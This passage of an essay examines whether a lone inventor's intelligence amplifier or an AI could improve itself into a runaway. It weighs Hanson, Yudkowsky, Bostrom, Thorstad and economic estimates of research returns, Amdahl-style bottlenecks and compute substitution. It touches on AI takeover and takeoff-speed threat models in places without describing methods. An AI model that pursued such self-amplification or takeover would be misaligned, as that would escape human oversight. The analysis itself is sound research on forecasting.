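Shulman and Bostrom considered a way to avoid most of the waiting. Scientists might one day turn cells from a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, all in a laboratory. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add at most 65 IQ points before anyone was born, and ten rounds at most 130. Each round might take months instead of decades, but nobody would benefit until the final embryo had grown up, which would take another twenty years. The result would be one very large increase in intelligence after a long delay, and the people it produced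 would have to start the next series from the beginning.

A slow amplifier could still lead to a fast takeoff indirectly. Someone born through selection in the 2030s might discover in the 2060s how to build a device that improves itself within days. But the speed would then come from that device, and the argument about the lone inventor would have to be made again for it.

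## Why each improvement may make the next one harder

Even if the inventor can redesign her device in weeks, without having to recover from surgery or raise children, her loop of improvements may not run away. That depends on how quickly the redesigns get harder, which the growth equation doesn't specify. Hanson's 1998 comment on Vinge's essay focused on this question, and economists have since measured in several fields how quickly improvements get harder.

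### The easy improvements come first

Hanson thought many people pictured a single engineer working on the task "make myself 1% smarter". In this picture, being 1% smarter lets her do mental work 1% faster, and each further 1% is exactly as hard to find as the last. If the first improvement takes her a month, each later one takes slightly less time than the one before, and an endless series of them takes 101 months in total, or just under eight and a half years.

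The result depends on every improvement being equally hard. If each one took 1 per cent more work than the last, the added work would cancel her extra speed, and at 2 per cent she would slow down from the start.

Hanson argued that the task gets harder because people make the easiest improvements first. He gave four examples, some better than others.

His first example was schooling. Students get smarter as they learn, and they also learn how to learn, so education has some feedback. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the gain in productivity from further schooling eventually falls. Learning to read helps with nearly everything, while a fifth year of graduate work helps mainly with the thesis. Schooling illustrates diminishing returns fairly well, but unlike the inventor, who redesigns her device, students don't usually redesign their school as they go.

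Hanson also pointed to factory workers, whose productivity improves more and more slowly, following a power law. Suppose each doubling of a worker's experience cuts the time per item by a fifth. The tenth doubling requires making 512 times as many items as the first. Even though she keeps getting faster, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before. Although this is a good model of someone getting used to a device, it is a poor model of someone inventing the next one.

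The third example was the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach. Scores rose steadily, without accelerating. But very few of the people who scored higher went on to work on raising scores, so the feedback loop was weak to begin with.

The chip engineers are the closest case, and Hanson made much the same point to Clemmensen in 1996. Computers and better communications had made engineers much "smarter" in practice, but Moore's Law did not speed up. In Hanson's words, "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

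He made a separate point about the whole economy. If people can suddenly do certain calculations faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps once. In an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, a sudden gain of 20 per cent equals about six years of growth, but afterwards the economy still grows by 3 per cent a year. The growth rate rises only if the gain speeds up the search for further gains.

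Hanson accepted that a one-off gain makes the economy bigger, and that a bigger economy might grow faster. But this process would already have been running for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect growth faster than the historical trend. He also expected spurts of growth when people first learned to modify copies of human minds running on computers, because some modifications would be easy.

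### Hanson's reply on Moore's Law

In Yudkowsky's calculation, each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next. This assumes that doubling the research halves the time it takes. In a reply included by Finney and colleagues, Hanson considers two readings of that assumption and rejects both.

The first reading, that the speed of progress depends on humanity's total thinking power, fits the record of computing poorly. For most of history, the population grew enormously while computers did not improve at all. The population had also roughly tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match.

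The second possibility is that the doubling time depends on the number of people who work on hardware. Hanson said that doubling times had not kept pace with that number over the previous half century either, and then asked, "Anyone have figures on this?" He added that putting a great many people into computer research in 1700 would not have achieved much. He also did not think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if the world doubled the number of hardware researchers the next year.

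Hanson had made a broader version of the argument eleven days earlier. He pointed out that human progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the brain ran at the same speed, and that processors became far faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that there might not yet have been enough computing power to make a difference. He thought computers would have more total thinking power than people in a few decades, and later billions of times more. Hanson replied that if this total grew at the current rate, it would still double only every two years or so.

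Finney's answer is reasonable. If computers do 1 per cent of the research, making them twice as fast adds very little, and a steady trend shows only that their share was small. Hanson's thought experiment about 1700 also fails, because nobody then had the physics or the factories. But Hanson's general point holds, because a positive feedback loop ran for fifty years in the field where one would most expect a runaway, and growth stayed about exponential.

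### Does it matter that the brain stayed the same?

The argument resumed in December 1998, when Billy Brown, another member of the list, wrote that more advanced technology takes more work to improve, so any takeoff would be slow. Hanson repeated two of his examples. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that all of them assumed roughly constant intelligence and no positive feedback. He said that Moore's Law improves hardware and design software but not brains, and that the Flynn effect "improves brains, not evolution".

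The reply works better for chips than for IQ. Evolution did not produce the Flynn effect. If Hanson's explanation is right, people produced it through better teaching, and those people were getting smarter too.

Hanson pictured an engineer working down a list of possible improvements from the easiest to the hardest. Yudkowsky's more interesting point was that each gain in intelligence produces a new list, because a smarter engineer notices improvements that she could not have thought of before. This can happen, as when someone who has learned calculus finds some problems trivial that used to be impossible. But the new list also runs from easy items to hard ones, and its easy items may not be as good as those on the old list.

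Hanson called this a theory of a "magic something else". In that theory, the improvements in IQ, knowledge, communication and design tools didn't count as feedback, because real intelligence was something different that had never improved. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Neanderthals could have said the same about the next kind of mind, and that "Still the Cro-Magnons came." In his account, the period before modern human intelligence lasted three million years and the current one has lasted fifty thousand. He expected the next period to last a few weeks at most.

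Those figures don't support the forecast. The second period is one-sixtieth as long as the first, and another reduction by the same factor would give about 830 years. The argument was also an odd one for Yudkowsky to use, because in September he had rejected every comparison Hanson offered, from cities to scientific progress, and had called reasoning by analogy worthless.

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question with more care in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it by accepting more inflation, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern broke down. Lucas concluded that a trend is safe to project only if its underlying causes stay the same.

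Yudkowsky applied this to chips. Moore's Law describes how fast human engineers improve chips as each improvement gets harder, so the speed should change if the engineers do. He imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people and complete a year of thought in 31 seconds. He argued that it would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design a better chip.

Yudkowsky once asked Ray Kurzweil why his graphs continued Moore's Law smoothly past the point where a cheap computer has a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the designers' intelligence, which would keep progress on the graph's schedule. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

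He is right about that. Changing the designers ought to change the speed, and a steady trend under one set of designers doesn't show that all designers would produce it. He also suggested that Intel, the chip maker, may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, in which case the steady trend partly reflects Intel's budgets. But we can't tell from any of this how steeply the difficulty rises. Very fast minds would get through the easy problems quickly and could then spend a long time on the hard ones.

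Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. A machine that puts a million units of work into improving itself gets 13.8 units back (the natural logarithm of a million), and when it adds those to its effort, the next return is still 13.8. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed to Hanson, AI raises economic growth step by step, with no single system contributing much. In an "intelligence explosion", a system gets back more than it puts in, and quickly enough to keep reinvesting. (Hanson's version is not exactly slow. By 1998 he was predicting a world economy that might double in as little as a month.)

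His main evidence against a fizzle was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, he argued, the fossil record ought to look different. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified", but it does count against very steep diminishing returns up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about higher levels, and natural selection could not identify the easy fixes in advance.

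Yudkowsky also complained that anyone who reasons from past cases can pick the ones that suit them. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. The way to avoid this is to measure how much harder the work gets in each field.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

A runaway depends on an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, the best machine it can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its predecessor could design. Each generation therefore improves on the last by 10 per cent, and 25 generations give more than a tenfold gain.

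In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined Chalmers's defence of the thesis. Chalmers had written that even small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have created nothing of importance.

Thorstad made two objections. The example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

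Both objections are sound, and the second applies directly to the lone inventor. Her device might add 30 points to her IQ and still leave her worse at designing amplifiers than a less intelligent colleague with twenty years of experience. Someone could defend the thesis by replacing "intelligence" with "ability to design the next system" throughout, but then the example of Turing would no longer support it.

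### Bostrom, Moore's Law and the size of a step

Thorstad also discussed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In his main example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. The system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

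Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Developers could add more hardware, train a system on a bigger library, or make quick improvements to the first working copy of a human brain. Thorstad found these plausible but saw no reason to expect an explosion from any of them. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever piece of software might be the only thing missing, in which case a programmer in a basement could start the process. Thorstad answered that this is possible, but that Bostrom offered no evidence that it is likely. The same answer applies to the very similar case of Clemmensen's student.

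The dispute over Moore's Law is more important. Bostrom reasoned that if a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, then recalcitrance must be falling in proportion. Thorstad replied that the effort was nowhere near constant. He cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper compares progress in several fields with the research behind it, and so provides the figures that Hanson had asked for. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept Moore's Law going by putting in far more people and money.

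Thorstad concluded that recalcitrance had been rising, and that on Bostrom's model growth would not even be exponential. The eighteen-fold figure alone doesn't show this. A doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, but it also added far more transistors. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over the period, so a doubling from the 2014 level adds about three million times as many transistors to a chip as one from the 1971 level. The research needed for each additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom measured recalcitrance per unit, and on that measure it fell nearly as fast as he had assumed.

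Thorstad's case therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Murphy's Counterpoint, proposed by Vinge, describes the same relationship.

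This is good evidence that faster hardware alone brings disappointing gains. Alexander Chislenko, one of the 1998 commenters, had warned that a million times more speed and memory might only turn a simulated insect into "a lot of very fast insects". But how large a linear gain is depends on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, whoever the players are. If a programme gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve tenfold each time.

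Chess also shows what better software can do. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The later program would have scored about 95 per cent against Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power.

Thorstad granted that falling returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He was disputing an increase of several orders of magnitude. The inventor may not need that much, since a tenfold advantage over everyone else would already be extraordinary.

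### From chips to the whole economy

The chip figures also give an estimate of *r*, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the research behind it. Chips doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so *r* is about 5. If λ is 1, so that twice the research brings twice the speed, β is about 0.19.

Chip design therefore got much harder, but *r* is still far above 1. Although Hanson was right that the difficulty rose, rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out a runaway.

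A high *r* is consistent with Moore's Law never accelerating, because research effort rose only eighteen-fold while chips improved three-million-fold. Yudkowsky, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, made this point by noting that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, every doubling in chip power could have doubled the research, and progress would have sped up.

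The engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and the figure of 0.19 already includes that help, because it counts only people and money as inputs. Even with better tools, the industry needed more and more people. So Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about a different loop. Computer-aided engineering was not enough to keep Moore's Law going by itself, let alone speed it up, but replacing the engineers with something that improved as fast as the chips could have been enough.

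The economy as a whole is very different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how research affects total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For 1930 to 2015, it revises an earlier estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4 and uses 0.75 for λ, which makes *r* about 0.31. The earlier β gives almost the same *r*, 0.32, if λ is 1.

| Field | λ | β | *r* | Extra research needed after each doubling to keep the same pace |
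|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 1 (assumed) | 0.19 | about 5 | 14 per cent |
| The whole economy, 1930–2015 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | About nine times as much in total |

The last column shows how much each doubling in amplifier quality would have to raise the inventor's research productivity to keep her from slowing down. If amplifiers were like chips, each doubling would have to make her only 14 per cent more productive, beyond what ordinary tools did for chip engineers, and any larger gain would speed her up. If amplifiers were like the economy, each doubling would have to make her nine times as productive.

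Part of this gap arises because doubling the transistors on a chip is a modest improvement to most users, while doubling an economy's productivity transforms the country. If economists measured chips by their usefulness, *r* would be lower. For example, if it took 36 times as many transistors to double the amount of research a computer can do, the *r* for chips, measured in research, would be almost exactly 1. So an *r* above 1 is evidence for a runaway only if it measures doublings in the ability to do research.

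A low *r* doesn't always mean slow progress either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also works out what would happen if AI expanded the research workforce so much that effective research effort grew fivefold a year for a decade. Even with an *r* of 0.31, productivity would be about 50 times as high by the end of the decade, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Growth in research effort, driven from outside the loop, would outpace the difficulty, so this wouldn't be a self-sustaining explosion.

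The growth figures also don't show why progress takes more and more research. Later discoveries may be harder, as Hanson thought. Yudkowsky instead suspected that social factors reduce the average scientist's contribution about as fast as science can hire new people. Both explanations fit the figures because we can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth.

If crowding is the main problem, the lone inventor avoids it, because she becomes more productive without hiring anybody. But if the discoveries themselves get harder, working alone doesn't help. Thorstad favours the second explanation and compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. Human researchers also slow down partly because they struggle to keep up with a growing body of knowledge, and he allows that machines would be better at this.

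### Estimates for AI software

AI research has already made some of its easy discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples. Developers removed duplicated text from web pages used as training data, and worked out how to divide a given amount of computing power between a bigger model and more data. Both discoveries brought large gains, but neither can be made again.

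*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho the most detailed on returns to software research. They estimated *r* in several settings and found that it may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence was inconclusive. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, puts their result at around 1.25 across fields such as computer vision and computer chess. At that value, research effort has to rise by 74 per cent after each doubling to keep the same pace. At 1.39, the average Chan and colleagues calculated from three subfields, it has to rise by 65 per cent.

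The two values are similar but have very different components. By default, *GATE* sets λ at 0.4, which makes β 0.32, whereas Chan and colleagues have a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The gap between λ and β is much smaller in *GATE*, so growth accelerates more slowly. With the same starting growth rate as in the earlier example, *GATE*'s values give a blow-up after 81 months, compared with about 17 months for Chan and colleagues.

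A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It means that doubling research makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists expect it to be less than twice as fast because some work is duplicated. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. This isn't a correction, since a better estimate would probably change both numbers, but it shows that a fairly small difference in the estimates can decide whether progress accelerates.

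*GATE* treats its own figure as very uncertain and allows for roughly a tenfold range in β. If that range is centred on the default, *r* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. (One calculation in the paper uses 0.14 for λ instead of 0.4. With the same β, this would put *r* at 0.44. It may just be a slip.)

The underlying data have more serious problems. AI developers increased their computing power very quickly during the years these estimates cover. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, or at least needed them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. An AI system that improved its software on a fixed set of machines might benefit less from its next good idea.

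This could easily change the answer. An *r* of 1.39 would fall to 1 if 28 per cent of the measured doublings in software quality were really due to more computing power, and an *r* of 1.25 would fall to 1 if 20 per cent were.

Another error could instead make the estimate of *r* too low. Existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. But developers have also reduced the computing power needed to run a finished model, which matters at least as much to a company that wants to run thousands of artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues say a proper estimate should combine the two, and that nobody knows whether the returns are similar. Counting both could raise *r*, because the same researchers would have produced more progress than the current figures include.

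Chan and colleagues add that models of this kind have been shown to work only at growth rates of a few per cent a year. Growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster, and the models could fail at those rates.

AI researchers are divided, but most lean against an explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites surveys in which the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high human level, a figure that has stayed fairly stable across surveys. These are opinions, and probably few respondents had tried to estimate *r*.

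For AI software, the best estimates are slightly above 1, but the errors are large enough that the true value could be on either side. These estimates are weak evidence about a device for the human brain, for which the nearest evidence comes from medicine. Thorstad cites figures showing that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Medical research thus became at least forty times as expensive per drug, a steeper rise than the eighteen-fold one for chips, and drugs did not become three million times better in return.

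## What research needs besides intelligence

An inventor who thinks ten times as fast still has to order parts, wait for experiments to finish, raise money and get permission to operate. A cleverer chemist, for example, can't make patients respond to a drug any sooner. If these steps don't speed up, they will eventually take up most of the inventor's time, even if good ideas remain easy to find. The growth equation doesn't account for this because it combines everything that goes into research in a single quantity, which rises as the amplifier improves.

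### More's surge

Max More made this objection in his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He was sure that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would follow quickly and that the world would then change within days or weeks.

He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get slower minds to cooperate. Speed would not make it more imaginative. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not managed to build anything smarter with it. He thought humans could keep up with a fast mind by dividing the work among themselves, though this helps more with testing many ideas than with a single difficult one. In his view, enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

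More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", partly because he thought a superintelligence would need a lot of money and help to change the world, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics or nanotechnology already existed. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign how they worked.

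Two other commenters made related points. Gregory Benford wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly and there will always be breakdowns and power failures. Alexander Chislenko, who had warned that more computing power might only produce very fast insects, thought further progress would need better designs, which would have to come from slow humans or automated evolution. Automated evolution requires many trials. Chislenko noted that these are slow for spacecraft controls and that safety rules limit them for nuclear power stations and heart transplants. Trials of brain implants are also slow and limited by safety rules.

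More's obstacles are real, but he didn't estimate how much they would slow things down. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who make this kind of argument often claim that some scarce input will hold back growth but don't calculate how much growth it would still allow. A delay that takes up 1 per cent of a project is very different from one that takes up half. More was also mainly discussing how fast the whole world would change, whereas the inventor only needs her next device to arrive quickly, which requires far fewer people's help.

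### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a share *f* of a project's time goes on work that the device speeds up *k* times, while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of its original time, so the total speed-up is

*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. If 80 per cent of the inventor's work is thinking and she thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so she finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if her thinking took no time, she would finish only five times as fast.

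| Share of the work that speeds up | That work is 10 times as fast | That work is 100 times as fast | That work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A limit of five has a large effect on a loop. In the earlier example, each device doubled the inventor's ability, the first redesign took two years, and every redesign needed the same amount of work. If a fifth of that work can't speed up, the redesigns take 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years, and later ones approach 0.4 years. Ten doublings take 7.2 years instead of 4. Her ability can't blow up in finite time, because every redesign takes at least 0.4 years. But she still eventually doubles her ability about every five months, and rivals without the device would need 20 years for the same ten doublings.

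The bottleneck slows her much more if the improvements also get harder. Suppose each redesign takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, including 1.5 times as many experiments. With no bottleneck, her ability grows faster than the difficulty, and she finishes ten doublings in 7.5 years. With a fifth of the work stuck at its old speed, the ten doublings take 51 years. The second redesign is slightly quicker than the first, but by the fourth she is slowing down, and the tenth takes more than 15 years. The returns to research effort, *r*, are about 1.7 in this example, which would be enough for a runaway if all the work sped up.

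The formula assumes that she does the project in the same way, and a smarter researcher probably wouldn't. She could skip experiments whose results she can predict, get three answers from one test, or replace a test with a simulation. If she needed only half as much slow work, her speed-up in the first example would rise from 3.6 to 5.6, and its limit from 5 to 10. She might also find a design that avoids the slow step. This objection is strong because good researchers already differ greatly in how many experiments they waste.

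But she can't reason her way to every fact. Nobody knows how a particular brain will react to a new kind of electrode until someone implants it, and scar tissue takes time to form. The reply works best where theory is reliable and tests mostly confirm what people already expect, which doesn't describe brain research well.

### Hanson and the world's worst investment

More's second doubt was about the economy. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) concluded that a new technology could make the whole economy grow explosively only if it greatly improved the worst investment that anyone still considers worth funding.

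Investors fund the most promising projects first and work down the list until the next project pays too little to persuade anyone to save for it. Suppose four projects return 20, 12, 8 and 5 per cent, and savers want at least 5 per cent. A new device raises the best project's return from 20 per cent to 60. Its owner gets rich, but the next person with money to invest is still offered 5 per cent, so people have no reason to save more. To raise the return on new savings, the device must also improve the projects at the bottom of the list, which could be anything from a warehouse to a small upgrade to a biscuit factory.

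Hanson also argued that very high returns rarely last if people anticipate them. Companies spend more and more trying to be first, until they can expect only an ordinary return from the attempt. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many very profitable opportunities, but several companies had earlier spent heavily competing for that position.

The argument about racing applies better to Sandberg's swell, in which many laboratories can see what is coming, than to the lone inventor. Others won't compete for a discovery they don't expect, so she could keep an unusually high return for a while.

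Three of the equations in Hanson's model are:

*r*<sub>m</sub> = *p* + *a* *g*

*r*<sub>m</sub> = *i* *A*

*g* + *n* = *s* *A*

Here *r*<sub>m</sub> is the market rate of return, with a subscript to distinguish it from the returns to research effort. The first equation describes the supply of savings. People want a return of *p* for waiting, plus more if they expect to be richer later, which depends on the growth of consumption per person, *g*, and their dislike of risk, *a*. In the second, *A* is the total yearly return on the worst project that gets funded, and *i* is the share the investor receives. Other people get the rest, for example by copying an invention. In the third, total growth (growth per person plus population growth, *n*) equals the fraction of capital used to make more capital, *s*, multiplied by its return. A fourth equation, *A* = *A*(*s*), describes the demand for savings,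 with the return on the worst funded project depending on how much people invest and on the projects that current technology makes possible.

For 1995, Hanson used *p* = 3 per cent, *a* = 1, *n* = 1.4 per cent, *i* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.34, with growth per person of 2 per cent. With these values, the worst project that gets funded returns 10 per cent a year, and the investor receives half of that.

His paper also gives a formula for growth per person:

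*g* = *s*(*p* − *n*)/(*i* − *a* *s*)

With the 1995 values, this gives 0.34 × 1.6/0.16, or 3.4 per cent. That is too high for growth per person, but it is exactly the total, 2 per cent plus 1.4 per cent for population. Solving the three equations for growth per person gives

*g* = (*s* *p* − *i* *n*)/(*i* − *a* *s*)

which comes to 2 per cent, as it should. The slip doesn't affect Hanson's main conclusion, because both formulas have the same denominator. As *s* approaches *i*/*a*, the denominator approaches zero and growth becomes extremely fast.

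The next table shows how good the worst project that gets funded must be at each growth rate. It keeps his other values and raises only the share of capital used to make more capital.

| Share of capital making more capital | Total return on the worst funded project | Return to the investor | Growth per person | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 per cent (1995) | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
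| 40 per cent | 16 per cent | 8 per cent | 5 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| 45 per cent | 32 per cent | 16 per cent | 13 per cent | 14.4 per cent |
| 48 per cent | 80 per cent | 40 per cent | 37 per cent | 38.4 per cent |

In the last row, the economy doubles about every two years, as computing power did for decades. The least profitable project that anyone funds would have to return 80 per cent a year, eight times as much as in 1995.

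Hanson thought that no single technology was likely to set off a sudden takeoff, because production needs many inputs, including land, energy, raw materials, trained specialists, distribution and regulatory approval. Even free electricity generation would make only a minor difference in the short run, he wrote, because most of the price of electricity pays for getting it to the customer. The price of computers was falling very fast, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and a particular industry was not.

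He did think that all new technologies together might eventually be enough. He estimated that in 1750 savings were 13 per cent of the level needed for explosive growth, and that by 1995 they had risen to 68 per cent. If that trend continued, they would reach the necessary level in about 2150. The forecast is shaky because the 1750 figure comes from two countries. It also assumes that investments benefit outsiders on balance. If they harmed outsiders, *i* would be above 1, and with *a* = 1 savings could never reach the necessary level.

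The model shows why a brilliant invention can leave world growth almost unchanged. But it describes the whole world economy, and an inventor could get ten years ahead in brain interfaces while total growth stayed at 3.4 per cent. The model becomes more relevant to her when she needs other people's factories, as Clemmensen's entity did in its second stage, because money and good designs would not immediately get her skilled machinists or building permits.

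Even with slow investment, growth could be very fast by economists' standards. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that can build AI workers cheaply, and find that delays of a few years in putting investment to use reduce its growth only slightly. They call growth explosive when it exceeds 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output takes more than two and a half years to double. Growth at that rate could transform the world within a generation, but it is far too slow for a takeover in three weeks.

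### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI research is useful for measuring such bottlenecks because it depends heavily on two inputs: researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If AI systems did the research, labour could become plentiful very quickly while the number of chips stayed about the same. The results would then depend on how well extra labour could make up for scarce computing power.

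Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, firms use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. When σ is 0, the two inputs work only in a fixed ratio, like lorries and drivers, and extra drivers are useless without more lorries. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour raises output, but only up to a ceiling. When σ is above 1, more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power.

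The usual formula for research output is

*F* = (*γ* *K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *γ*) *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where *K* is computing power, *L* is labour and *γ* (gamma) is the weight of computing power. If σ is 0.5 and computing power is fixed, this becomes the partial speed-up formula, with *f* equal to 1 − *γ*. The table gives computing power a weight of 0.2, purely as an illustration.

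| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.89 | 6.0 | Several hundred thousand |
| 2.58 | 7.7 | Unlimited |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in wages and the price of computing power with how much labour and computing power the firms used. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of 2.58 suggests that labour can replace computing power fairly easily.

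But the largest models also grew enormously, so an experiment on a model of nearly that size needed far more computing power in 2024 than in 2014. When the two economists counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they found that the cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, a laboratory that added a million brilliant researchers but ran no more large experiments would make no extra progress.

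These two answers imply different conditions for a runaway. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies: *r* must be above 1. If σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, discoveries must get easier as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then keep speeding up.

The answer depends largely on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If tests on a model a thousandth of the size reliably predict results at full size, the same chips can support a thousand times as many useful experiments. The calculation treats this ability to extrapolate as fixed, but a much smarter researcher might get better at it. This is a more specific version of the earlier reply about reorganising the work.

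The data can't settle the matter. Nobody outside the firms knew how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates would change little, but if it varied over time, either estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. They call the earlier findings on substitution inconclusive.

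One of the checks also calculated the price of computing power differently, and that change alone moved the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper calls the results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1 and 2.58 is above it. The difference may matter less in practice, because an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling in the table at several hundred thousand times the starting output, and an inventor would be far ahead of everyone long before she reached it. An elasticity near zero would be a much more serious problem for her.

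*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI systems can't yet do. It models people concentrating on those tasks while AI does the rest. Even if AI could do 80 per cent of the tasks in unlimited quantities, total research would have a ceiling. At the paper's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the ceiling is about 62 times what the people could do alone, compared with five times if the tasks had to stay in fixed proportions. The ceiling rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks, and the paper estimates that this is probably happening fast enough to support a runaway, though with wide uncertainty. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

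An intermediate outcome is a burst of progress that soon runs out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that has to run two processes. If each uses half of the computation and AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total only halves. AI would then have to improve the other process to make further progress. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however clever the programmer.

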